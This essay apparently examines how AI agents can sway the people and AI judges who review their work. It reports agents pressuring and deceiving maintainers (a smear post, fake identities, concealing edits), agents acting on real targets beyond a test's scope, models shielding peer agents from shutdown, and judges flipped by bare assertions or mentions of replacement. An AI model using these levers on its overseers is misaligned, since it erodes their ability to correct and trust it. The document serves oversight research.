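If an agent learns to treat reviewers differently, the company may learn very little about it from its overall figures. Suppose 50 reviewers each judge 100 changes a month and normally approve 80 of them. The agent finds one reviewer who responds well to confident explanations, and she starts to approve 98. Those 18 extra approvals in 5,000 raise the company's approval rate from 80 per cent to about 80.4 per cent, which is well within the ordinary variation from month to month.

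Her own figures look different, because a reviewer who approves 80 per cent of changes on average would almost never approve 98 out of 100 by chance. The company would still need to rule out an easy batch of work, for instance by giving some of the same changes to a fresh reviewer. It will think to do this only if it looks at each reviewer's figures separately.

The same applies to tests before an agent is deployed. If one reviewer in 50 is susceptible and the company tries the agent on ten reviewers, there is about an 82 per cent chance that the trial includes no susceptible reviewer. The agent would then behave well throughout, and the company would learn nothing about how it treats susceptible reviewers. Even careful reviewers can be susceptible if they are new, overworked, or unfamiliar with one part of the software, and any of these can change from one month to the next.

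One such reviewer out of 50 can do disproportionate damage if the agent, or the team that runs it, can influence who reviews each change. Either could send her the riskiest changes, and the other 49 reviewers would offer no protection against them.

### An attack on a reviewer's reputation

In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun publicly tried to pressure Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh helps decide which changes the project accepts. The agent had submitted a change intended to make the software faster. Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib required a human who could show that they understood any new code.

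The agent then published a blog post about Shambaugh. By his account, it had looked through his past contributions and searched for personal information about him, and it presented invented details as fact. It accused him of prejudice against AI and claimed that he had rejected the code because he felt threatened. In a second post, it urged others to fight back against "gatekeeping". The agent later apologised but kept submitting changes to other projects.

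Shambaugh at first thought that probably no human had told the agent to do this. Its operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared, but disclosed the agent's personality file, which contained instructions not to back down when it thought it was right and not to let anyone intimidate it.

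There are good reasons to doubt that the agent was fully autonomous. Its operator is anonymous, so nobody can check their account, and an operator who had ordered the attack would have had a strong reason to deny it. Even if the denial is true, the agent's instructions encouraged a combative reply. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* describes the agent as fully autonomous, but it relies on Shambaugh's first account, so it is not independent confirmation.

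The pressure on a reviewer is much the same either way. Shambaugh did not reverse his decision, and he called the attack ineffectual, though he thought it would work today against the right person. The project's written rule probably helped. He had rejected the code under that rule, not on a personal judgement of its quality, so an attack on his motives gave the project no reason to accept it. Without such a rule, a maintainer would have had to defend the decision alone. Even though this attempt failed, others who read the posts may hesitate to reject an agent's work.

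### Invented identities in a security test

A more elaborate attempt took place in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure what the models could do at their best, it gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks.

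In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It researched the project's maintainers and created several false identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) adds that the maintainer refused again after the false identities vouched for the code, and that the run then reached its time limit. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

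The maintainer had no role in the exercise but was doing the same job as the engineer at the payments company. Reviewers reasonably give weight to the opinions of others who have looked at the code. An agent with false identities exploits this habit by making its own opinion look like the agreement of several people.

The test conditions explain some of the behaviour. AISI had not told the agents to keep away from outsiders. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with adequate instructions. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. That is fair about the hacking, but the deception of people was more unusual. According to The Record, AISI noted that METR, another organisation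 that tests AI systems, had previously documented deception of automated graders but not of people.

### Two explanations of the same conduct

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October 2026, after sharing transcripts and discussing their findings. Both examined why Mythos 5 had treated a real person as part of the exercise. In AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to just before the agent submitted the harmful code. They edited the notes it had carried forward from earlier work, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the agent continue in a simulation, where it could do no harm, and separately asked it about the situation.

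After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25. A direct prohibition therefore worked much better than evidence that left the agent to draw its own conclusion.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 used a form of motivated reasoning. It gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated, and all of its clearly invalid reasons supported conclusions that let it carry on. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was not human, although many human programmers use such tools. The researchers suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that help complete a task, but they did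 not have enough information about Anthropic's training to test this.

Anthropic considered timing more important. Infobae reports that when Anthropic's researchers replayed the incident, inserting a warning before the attack began cut the share of runs in which Mythos 5 started it from 83 per cent to 13 per cent. Once the attack was under way, the agent stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when given explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic called this effect "momentum", because the agent's own progress notes made its chosen route look as if someone had already approved it.

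The two sets of results on warnings conflict less than they first seem to. AISI added its information when the agent was already about to submit the code, and Anthropic's explanation is that evidence has little effect by then. AISI also found that Mythos 5 became more likely to say the maintainer was simulated as the task went on, which fits that explanation.

Anthropic's and AISI's results differ more on how unusual Mythos 5 was. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that three other models began the attack in 0 to 13 per cent of Anthropic's replays. In AISI's replays, most of the other models frequently continued the attack, even though they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The figures are not directly comparable because AISI counted preparation for an attack as continuing and may have started its replays from a later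 point.

AISI also ran 100 new simulated scenarios with eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The other six did so in 8 per cent or fewer, and two never did. Some newer Anthropic models did much better, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not say whether the models had become safer. GPT-6 Astra usually concluded that its surroundings were fake, so its result is also hard to interpret.

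For the engineer, the difference between what an agent says and what it does matters more than how the models rank. If she asks an agent whether its plan could hurt anyone, she may get a correct and candid answer that doesn't predict what it will do next, so she learns more from checking what it has done.

The matplotlib post and the false identities were both attempts at influence, but neither amounted to capture because neither maintainer accepted the code. We can't tell from two refusals how often such attempts succeed, because a rejected change may leave a public quarrel, while a change approved under pressure looks like any other approval. AISI warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance.

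## Flattery, friendship and habit in repeated review

A maintainer can refuse one pushy submission and move on, but the engineer at the payments company deals with the same agent several times a day for months, so small influences can add up. The agent may praise her judgement, do her favours or become pleasant company, or it may be right so often that she stops checking its work. Any of these can raise her approval rate, but each leaves a different pattern in her decisions.

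### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to agree with or praise the person it is dealing with, whatever the merits. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 per cent more often than people did. When readers of an online forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

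The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with an AI model over eight rounds of chat. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's conduct as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the approving model rated how right they had been about one point higher on a seven-point scale, and they were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the quality of the model's answers about 9 per cent higher, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again.

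In another experiment, researchers rewrote the same advice in warm and neutral styles and found that only the endorsement, not the tone, affected how right people felt. Removing compliments from an agent's messages may therefore achieve little if the agent still endorses whatever the engineer decided before.

Participants who believed an AI system had written the advice rated it lower than those who believed a person had, but it influenced both groups equally. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people described the approving model as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. So asking the engineer whether her agent flatters her is unlikely to reveal much.

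The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral model, so criticism may have caused part of the gap by making people less sure of themselves. The participants were also judging their own behaviour in a quarrel, which is more personal than judging someone else's code.

Flattery should therefore matter most when the engineer's own judgement is in question. Suppose she approved a design in March, and a fault in June suggests it was wrong. If the agent assures her that the design was sound and offers a small patch, she can avoid admitting a mistake. The company would see that she seldom reverses her own approvals or asks for a second opinion, even if she remains strict about work unrelated to her past decisions. It could give a fresh reviewer 50 of her old approvals, along with the faults that have since appeared. If the fresh reviewer would reopen ten and she has reopened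 two, she may have become too sure of herself, though pride alone could have the same effect.

### Favours

*You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2017) tested whether a small gift can sway someone who decides on another person's behalf. In the laboratory experiment, a participant chose between two producers' products for a client, and one producer could give the participant a gift. The gift carried no information about the product, and the participant gained nothing by repaying it. Participants still favoured the giver at the client's expense, even though they understood why the producer had given the gift.

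The economists conclude that common safeguards, such as disclosing gifts or limiting their size, may not work. A company would therefore be unwise to assume that an agent's favours are harmless because they are small and everyone can see them.

The engineer may feel no debt to software that drafts the report she owes her manager, and the experiment can't settle this because the favours in it came from people. If she does feel indebted, she would probably be more lenient in the days after the agent helped her with something outside the review. The company could test this by comparing her decisions on those days with her decisions on other days. It would have to allow for the difficulty of the agent's work, since an agent may have more time to help in weeks when its own tasks are easy.

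### Auditors who return

Company auditors have long faced a similar problem, because they check the accounts of clients they see every year and want to keep. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that most of the resulting bias is unconscious. In the process it calls "moral seduction", pressure from the relationship builds up gradually, and professionals often don't notice how far it has compromised them. The article bases this theory on psychological research and does not measure the bias in real audits. The theory also relies on a motive that the engineer lacks, since she earns no fee from the agent.

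In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories that a member of the team had audited before. They also reported fewer when the factory paid for the audit, so familiarity and money both seem to affect what auditors report.

The study counted only the violations that auditors reported, and nobody knows how many there were. A returning auditor might reasonably skip something she had checked thoroughly the year before. She might also have come to know the managers and accept their explanations. Either would shorten her report, so a shorter report doesn't show which happened. Almost all the evidence on repeated review of AI agents has the same ambiguity.

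### Friendship with an AI system

The month-long study by Gausen's colleagues shows in more detail how repeated contact with a friendly AI system affects people. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it warmer or colder. The warmer versions joked, expressed feelings and showed interest in the user, while the colder ones were formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five versions, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

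| Measure (0–100 scale) | Warm versions compared with cold (points) |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Finding the AI engaging | +7.4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 |

The difference in helpfulness was too small to distinguish from zero throughout the month. People who had come to see the AI as more of a friend did not think it was more useful, which is mildly reassuring, even though the participants had no work to review.

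People's enjoyment fell while their attachment grew. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones for engagement in the first conversation, but only four points higher by the twentieth. Sadness at parting grew over the same period, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. An engineer who says she is a little bored with her agent may therefore still be reluctant to give it up.

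Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm model, and the extremely warm version put people off. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was only a little less warm than the version that produced the most attachment, so attachment can matter even at a company that doesn't use a companion app.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial of similar length, which followed 981 people using ChatGPT for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). Those who used it more reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than resulted from it. A companion study of real ChatGPT use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), found that a small group of users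 accounted for much of the emotional conversation. If reviewers are similar, most will form no attachment to an agent, though a few may form a strong one.

An engineer who likes her agent may find the same faults as any other reviewer but treat them more gently. She might mark a serious fault as minor, ask for a fourth attempt when she would have rejected a human contractor after the third, or argue against replacing the agent. To detect this, a company should compare the faults she lists with the decisions she makes, especially decisions that would end the relationship, since that is when participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial felt their attachment most.

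### A tester who spoke for the system he tested

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, concluded that LaMDA, a conversational language model he was testing, was sentient. His task since autumn 2021 had been to check whether it produced discriminatory or hateful speech. Nitasha Tiku reported his story in June 2022 in the Washington Post article *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*.

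Lemoine's conversations with LaMDA turned to religion, rights and personhood. He gave Google executives a document arguing that LaMDA was sentient, and they looked into his claims and rejected them. He also argued that Google should ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it, and he invited a lawyer to represent it. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. He then published a transcript of a conversation with LaMDA. Google fired him in July 2022.

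Lemoine began as a tester of LaMDA for Google and became an advocate for it. He appears to have been entirely sincere, and he lost his job over it, so neither bribes nor fear explains the change. However, he was not approving or rejecting LaMDA's work, and there is no sign that he let any hateful output pass. His loyalty changed, and a similar change in someone with the power to approve an AI's work could lead to capture.

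It is also a single case. Lemoine, who was a priest, said his conclusion rested on his religious beliefs, and others who worked with LaMDA did not share it. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that contact can push ordinary people slightly in the same direction. A month with a warm model made participants more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, but a single conversation had no detectable effect.

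### Approvals that become routine

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. By August 2026, they accepted 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These figures prove little on their own, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would also accept nearly all of them.

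Anthropic therefore ran a test in which the right answer was clear. It hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with one for an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published the result to support its upcoming decision to let an automated check replace most of these requests by default. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, and they might have been more careful if a bad command had put their own files at risk. Even so, 17 per cent is a poor result for people who had seen few requests, so boredom can't fully explain it.

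A decline within one session may be fatigue that passes overnight. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers a longer period, following 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents, across 11,429 reviews. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the share of agents' changes they approved rose by 14.5 percentage points, while approval of human programmers' code in the same projects fell. Reviewers wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on specific lines, although the typical change was no smaller. Reviews also took three and a half times as long to arrive, which the study attributes to changes waiting in a queue.

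General tiredness or a relaxed attitude to all code would have raised approval of human work too, so the cause seems to be connected with the agents. Reviewers may have approved the agents' code out of habit, or they may have learned that the agents were good. The size of a change is only a rough guide to its difficulty, and approvals and comments are not evidence of whether the approved code worked.

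Users can also turn a habit into a permanent setting. In June 2026, Anthropic found that almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that let some commands run without asking them, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A rule that a user creates when she is busy or tired still applies when she has the time and energy to review commands.

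Review can fail through no fault of the reviewer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions to run without review, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases the request did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, which even a careful user could not learn from the request.

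Refusing can also seem pointless. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, refused several requests, then watched the agent continue another way and couldn't tell whether it had stayed within the limit. A few experiences like this could teach a reviewer that refusing takes time and changes little.

An agent may also contribute to the habit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires, which could mean the agent is adapting to weak oversight. Outside attackers could also exploit reviewers' fatigue on purpose. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Google DeepMind expects attacks designed specifically to wear reviewers down.

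A reviewer who approves by habit spends about the same few seconds on every request, whether it renames a file or deletes a database. Unlike a flattered reviewer, she has no particular confidence in her past decisions, and unlike an attached one, she doesn't notice the faults. If a week of lighter work restores her attention, she was tired. If she is rested and reads other people's code properly but still approves this agent's work just as quickly, her history with the agent has changed how she reviews its work.

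### Trust the agent has earned

A reviewer who relaxes may be doing nothing wrong. Managers check a proven employee's work less closely than a new one's, and few people would call that capture. An engineer who tested the thousandth change as thoroughly as the first would waste time she could spend on riskier work.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so people who click through permission requests still challenge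 larger decisions.

These figures can be interpreted in other ways. A user who approves every step has less need to interrupt, so the two groups' interruption rates are not quite comparable. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treats the rise in interruptions as small. Users may also reject a plan because they dislike it, even if they haven't found a mistake. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

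The objection is right that less checking can be the correct response to a better agent. A full check is worth its cost if

e × d × L > c

where e is the share of changes that contain a serious fault, d is the chance that the check finds it, L is the loss if it gets through, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a check costs £40 of the engineer's time and finds four faults in five, and a fault that gets through costs £5,000. Checking then pays as long as more than 1 per cent of changes are faulty. If 8 per cent are faulty, each check saves £320 on average, and she should check everything. If the agent improves until only 0.5 per cent are faulty, a check saves £20, and she is right to skip most of them.

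A fault in the login code might cost £100,000, so by the same inequality, checking changes to it is worthwhile unless fewer than one in 2,000 is faulty. A reviewer who has learned that the agent is reliable should still check these changes, but one who approves by habit will skip them along with the rest.

She also needs evidence that the fault rate has fallen. If she carries out 100 full checks and finds no faults, the true rate could still be nearly 4 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. She would need about 370 clean checks in a row to be confident that it was below 1 per cent. If she stops checking after the first 100, she will learn almost nothing from her next 500 approvals, because she will hear only about faults that cause visible damage. Even so, she may well feel that all 600 approvals are evidence that the agent is reliable.

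### Whether leniency follows the error rate

A reviewer's leniency reflects learning rather than capture if it tracks the agent's real error rate. The company has to measure that rate independently of her approvals, for example by having fresh reviewers check a random sample of changes in depth and by tracing faults that appear after release.

If the agent gets better every month while the engineer checks less every month, the two trends will match whether or not one caused the other. The company learns more when the agent gets worse, as it might after an update or a move to an unfamiliar part of the software. The invented figures below show the difference.

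| Month | Faulty changes per 100 | Full checks per 100 by a reviewer who learns | Full checks per 100 by a captured reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 90 | 90 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 7, after an update | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 8 | 90 | 20 |

The two reviewers look identical until month 7. The company shouldn't expect either to react instantly, because neither can know at once that the update has made the agent worse. But 20 checks a month on randomly chosen changes should turn up one or two faults. The reviewer who learns finds them and starts checking more. A captured reviewer may miss them because her checks have become a formality, or find them and accept the agent's explanation that they were isolated slips.

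Neither of the main studies of habit provides this comparison. After 50 harmless requests, the testers in Anthropic's experiment had good reason to expect another, but they could have recognised the dangerous command by reading it, which takes seconds. With c that small and L potentially large, they should have kept reading according to the inequality, so their lapse is hard to defend as learning. It is harder to judge whether the reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* had learned or lapsed. To find out, someone would have to count the faults in the changes they approved early and in those they approved late.

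A reviewer who bases trust on an agent's error rate can still be misled, because the record covers only the kind of work that produced it. An agent's 500 sound changes to the help pages are very little evidence of how it will handle refunds. If the agent behaves well on routine work and badly when the stakes are high, whether by design or by accident of training, its average error rate will stay low and the reviewer's trust will look justified until a serious fault occurs.

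## How AI overseers are swayed

The payments company could give the engineer's job to another AI system, which would review changes at any hour without getting tired. Researchers call such a system an LLM judge because it runs on a large language model. For each case, the company's software gives the model a text containing the review policy, the record (here the new code and the test results) and often the agent's own explanation of its work. The model returns a verdict, usually with reasons. It starts each case from the same state unless the company lets it keep notes.

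An agent can influence an AI overseer in four ways, even though the overseer has no career to protect and no use for gifts. Anything in the text the overseer reads can sway it. The overseer may favour the agent because both are AI systems, run on the same model or belong to the same team. The agent may also influence the notes the overseer keeps in memory between cases, or the feedback the company later uses to train the overseer.

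### The agent's account of its own work

*OSReward* (2026) tested AI judges of agents that operate a computer through its screen. The judges used screenshots and the agent's own narrative to decide whether the agent had completed its task. Many accepted nearly all the successful runs but also accepted many failed ones. Their verdicts depended far more on the narrative than on the screenshots, so they tended to miss a failed run that ended with a claim of success. A few stricter judges, including GPT-5.2, caught more failures but also rejected more successful runs.

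The payments agent could benefit from the overseer's trust in its reports without planning to deceive. If it wrongly reports that it kept the refund check in the code, the overseer may believe the report even though the code shows otherwise.

Warning an AI overseer that its evidence may be unreliable may help it catch more faults, but it can also cause more false alarms. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) studied judges that used a supplied record to check whether documents were up to date. When the record had gaps, the judges missed faults that they could catch from the texts alone. When told that the record might be wrong or incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of these faults, but their false alarms also rose to about the level they had reached without any record. Both models seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, though it would have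 been better to weigh the two case by case. Gemma, the only open-weight model among the judges, caught at most 5 of 24 such faults whatever the warning. These results are tentative because the study used only 24 pairs of documents.

The length and order of answers can also affect a judge's verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added harmless padding to answers and found that the weakest of its eight judges scored 0.55 on a measure of bias towards length, compared with about 0.13 for the stronger ones. Swapping the order of two answers changed 15 per cent of even a strong judge's verdicts.

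An AI judge that isn't swayed by changes in wording may still miss changes in meaning. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits to claims, some of which changed only the wording and some the meaning. Seven judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when only the wording changed, but 0.319 for changing it when the meaning changed. They usually noticed when a claim had become broader but often missed when it had become more certain. An agent that writes "this fixes the fault" when the evidence supports only "this may fix the fault" could therefore benefit from the stronger claim without the overseer asking for stronger evidence.

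The overseer's context may also include what will happen after its verdict. In *Context Over Content* (2026), three judges rated the safety of AI responses, with or without a statement about the consequences of their ratings. Where the statement made them more lenient, the share of unsafe responses they caught fell by 7 to 30 per cent. The paper reports leniency in 58 of 72 comparisons, but this overstates the effect's consistency because the count includes comparisons in which nothing changed. Even so, an agent might gain by mentioning in its summary that the company would replace it if the overseer rejected its work.

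### When the agent answers back

*Jagged Judges* (2026) points out that most AI judges give one verdict and probably never receive an objection. But a company may let the agent respond to a rejection, and the overseer may then reverse a correct verdict.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models from 2024 and 2025 multiple-choice questions and kept the ones that another model had answered differently. The tested model was right in about half of these cases, and the other model in the rest. The researchers then showed the tested model the other answer, either next to its own for a neutral comparison or as a user's reply. The table gives the average results for the eight models.

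| How the other answer reached the model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side with its own | 31% | 56% |
| As a reply, with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| As a reply, neutrally worded, with no reasoning | 16% | 32% |
| As a reply saying "The answer should be X" | 76% | 93% |

Seven of the eight models accepted an argument more often when it came as a reply than when it appeared in a side-by-side comparison. In all eight, a bare assertion of a different answer overturned more correct answers than a complete argument did. The neutral reply contained no more reasoning than the assertion but had far less effect, perhaps partly because it asked the model to consider its earlier analysis.

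The models did correct wrong answers more readily than they abandoned right ones. Whether an overseer should listen to objections therefore depends on how often it was right to begin with. If a is the share of disputed verdicts that were right, hearing a full argument improves the overseer's decisions only if

0.66 × (1 − a) > 0.45 × a

which means that a must be below about 0.6. Suppose the overseer rejects 100 changes, 90 of them correctly, and the agent disputes every rejection with a full argument. At Kim and Khashabi's rates, the overseer would abandon about 41 correct rejections and withdraw 7 mistaken ones, so only 56 of its 100 decisions would now be right. If the agent simply insisted that the answer should be approval, 31 would be right.

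These figures probably exaggerate the danger for code review. Questions on which two models disagree are likely harder than average, and an overseer that can run the code has better evidence than its first impression. The models are also more than a year old. But newer tests still give cause for concern. *Jagged Judges* put nine judges under pressure on 14 tasks and found none that consistently kept its right verdicts or corrected its wrong ones.

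Repeating a question does not reveal whether an AI judge will change its verdict when challenged. The judges in *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) were highly consistent when asked the same question again or given an added neutral prompt, but they reversed their verdicts when challenged. Neither their confidence nor their later justifications showed which verdicts were vulnerable. Kim and Khashabi noticed that models seldom apologised when they gave way, and instead changed or dropped their original reasoning to fit the new answer. A manager who read only the final explanation would see a coherent case for approval.

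The overseer does not remember a reversal of this kind after the conversation ends, but the agent can use the same reply again with the same chance of success. If training has made such replies a habit, the overseer's decisions will shift in the agent's favour for as long as the company allows replies, even though the overseer itself has not changed.

### A shared taste for AI-written text

An AI overseer may also favour the way AI systems write. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write alternatives. The same five models then chose between the human and AI versions, seeing each pair in both orders. People also chose between the versions, without knowing who had written which.

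| Items | Models choosing GPT-4's text | People choosing GPT-4's text | Models choosing GPT-3.5's text | People choosing GPT-3.5's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The comparison with people is meant to rule out the possibility that the AI versions were simply better. If they were, people should have preferred them about as often. But only 13 people took part, six for each type of item, and the researchers call this part of the study preliminary.

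Yu (2025) objected in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that the models were not told who had written each text, so their choices may not show that they recognised AI authorship. Laurito and colleagues had not claimed that the models recognised it, and were testing the effect of style. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) also defended the human texts in *Reply to Yu et al*. These texts came from real shops, published papers and Wikipedia. Professionals or experts had typically written the shop texts and papers, so poor human writing is not an obvious explanation for the models' choices.

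If a model favours only its own text, rather than AI text in general, a company could avoid the problem by choosing an overseer that runs on a different model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data to test whether models gave extra preference to their own writing. The analysis accounted for how attractive each model's writing was to all five models and how much each model liked AI text in general. The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected an extra preference of five points, but it could not detect one below about three.

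By contrast, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 per cent of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he says readers should weigh his analysis with that interest in mind. He used the original team's public data, so others can check the result.

Research is mixed on whether AI judges favour their own answers or those of related models. Żatuchin cites a test in which 20 judges compared pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Several other studies found that judges favoured models from their own family by 3 to 12 points. Another found that when strong judges prefer their own answers on tasks with a checkable solution, those answers are usually right.

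The models in Laurito and colleagues' experiment chose between two descriptions of the same thing. They did not have to look for faults or decide whether a single piece of work was good enough, as an overseer does. The risk is clearest at a company where people and AI agents submit work to the same AI overseer. If the overseer prefers the agents' descriptions, it may reject equally good human work more often.

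### Favouring members of a group

Language models learn from human writing, which often expresses loyalty to "us" and suspicion of "them". Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, asked 77 models to complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, and some of those with further training, wrote more favourably about their own group and more negatively about others. These completions do not show that the models would also make biased decisions.

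*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated scientific conference in which 50 language-model agents wrote papers and reviewed each other's for ten rounds. The researchers told ten of the agents that they belonged to one of two informal alliances of five. A reviewer could score a paper honestly, mark a rival's paper two levels too low, or give an ally's paper the top score. Each dishonest review carried a 1 per cent chance of an audit, which led to a two-round suspension.

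In simulations run on a DeepSeek model, alliance members marked outsiders down in 75 per cent of the cases where they could, while reviewers outside the alliances marked rivals down in 12 per cent. With a Qwen model, the rates were 30 and 13 per cent. Members were supposed to maximise the success of the whole alliance, which gave them a reason to mark outsiders down, so Li and colleagues reran the simulation and told members to count only their own papers. DeepSeek members still marked outsiders down in 39 per cent of cases and Qwen members in 26 per cent, far more often than other reviewers did. A simple program that maximised its own acceptances showed no such difference.

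Members also gave their allies' papers the top score about 95 per cent of the time, even when they were supposed to care only about their own. They may have been trading favours, much as in Leppamaki's model, since the game had no fixed end and an ally could reciprocate.

The rules openly offered the agents a choice of dishonest scores, which no sensible company would do, so the rates are little evidence of how often a real overseer would cheat. The simulation is more useful as evidence about loyalty between agents. All 50 agents ran on the same model, but that did not make them loyal to each other. Belonging to a named group had a large effect, and members of an alliance turned on the agents outside it. A company that tells its agent and its overseer that they are teammates may therefore create a loyalty that would not otherwise exist.

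### Protecting a colleague from shutdown

Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models protect other AI systems from being switched off, a behavior they called peer preservation. *Peer Preservation in LLMs: A Replication and Deep Dive* repeats their main experiments with five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

In one test, a model grades 20 pieces of another agent's work, which the researchers have made bad enough to fail. If the work fails, the company will retire the agent. In another test, the model summarises and grades a year of financial results. The results show steady losses and deserve a C, which would trigger the other agent's shutdown. Further tests give the model a chance to disable the shutdown mechanism or move the files that contain the agent to another server. The model also sees a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, which indicates how well it and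 the agent have worked together.

Models tended to favour the other agent, and more so when the two had worked together well. The replication found effects in the same direction in most scenarios, but not always of the same size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter's team reran Gemini 3 Flash with an unchanged setup, their results also differed from those they had published. The replication reports its sample size as 50 runs in one place and 100 in another, which is another reason to treat its exact rates with caution.

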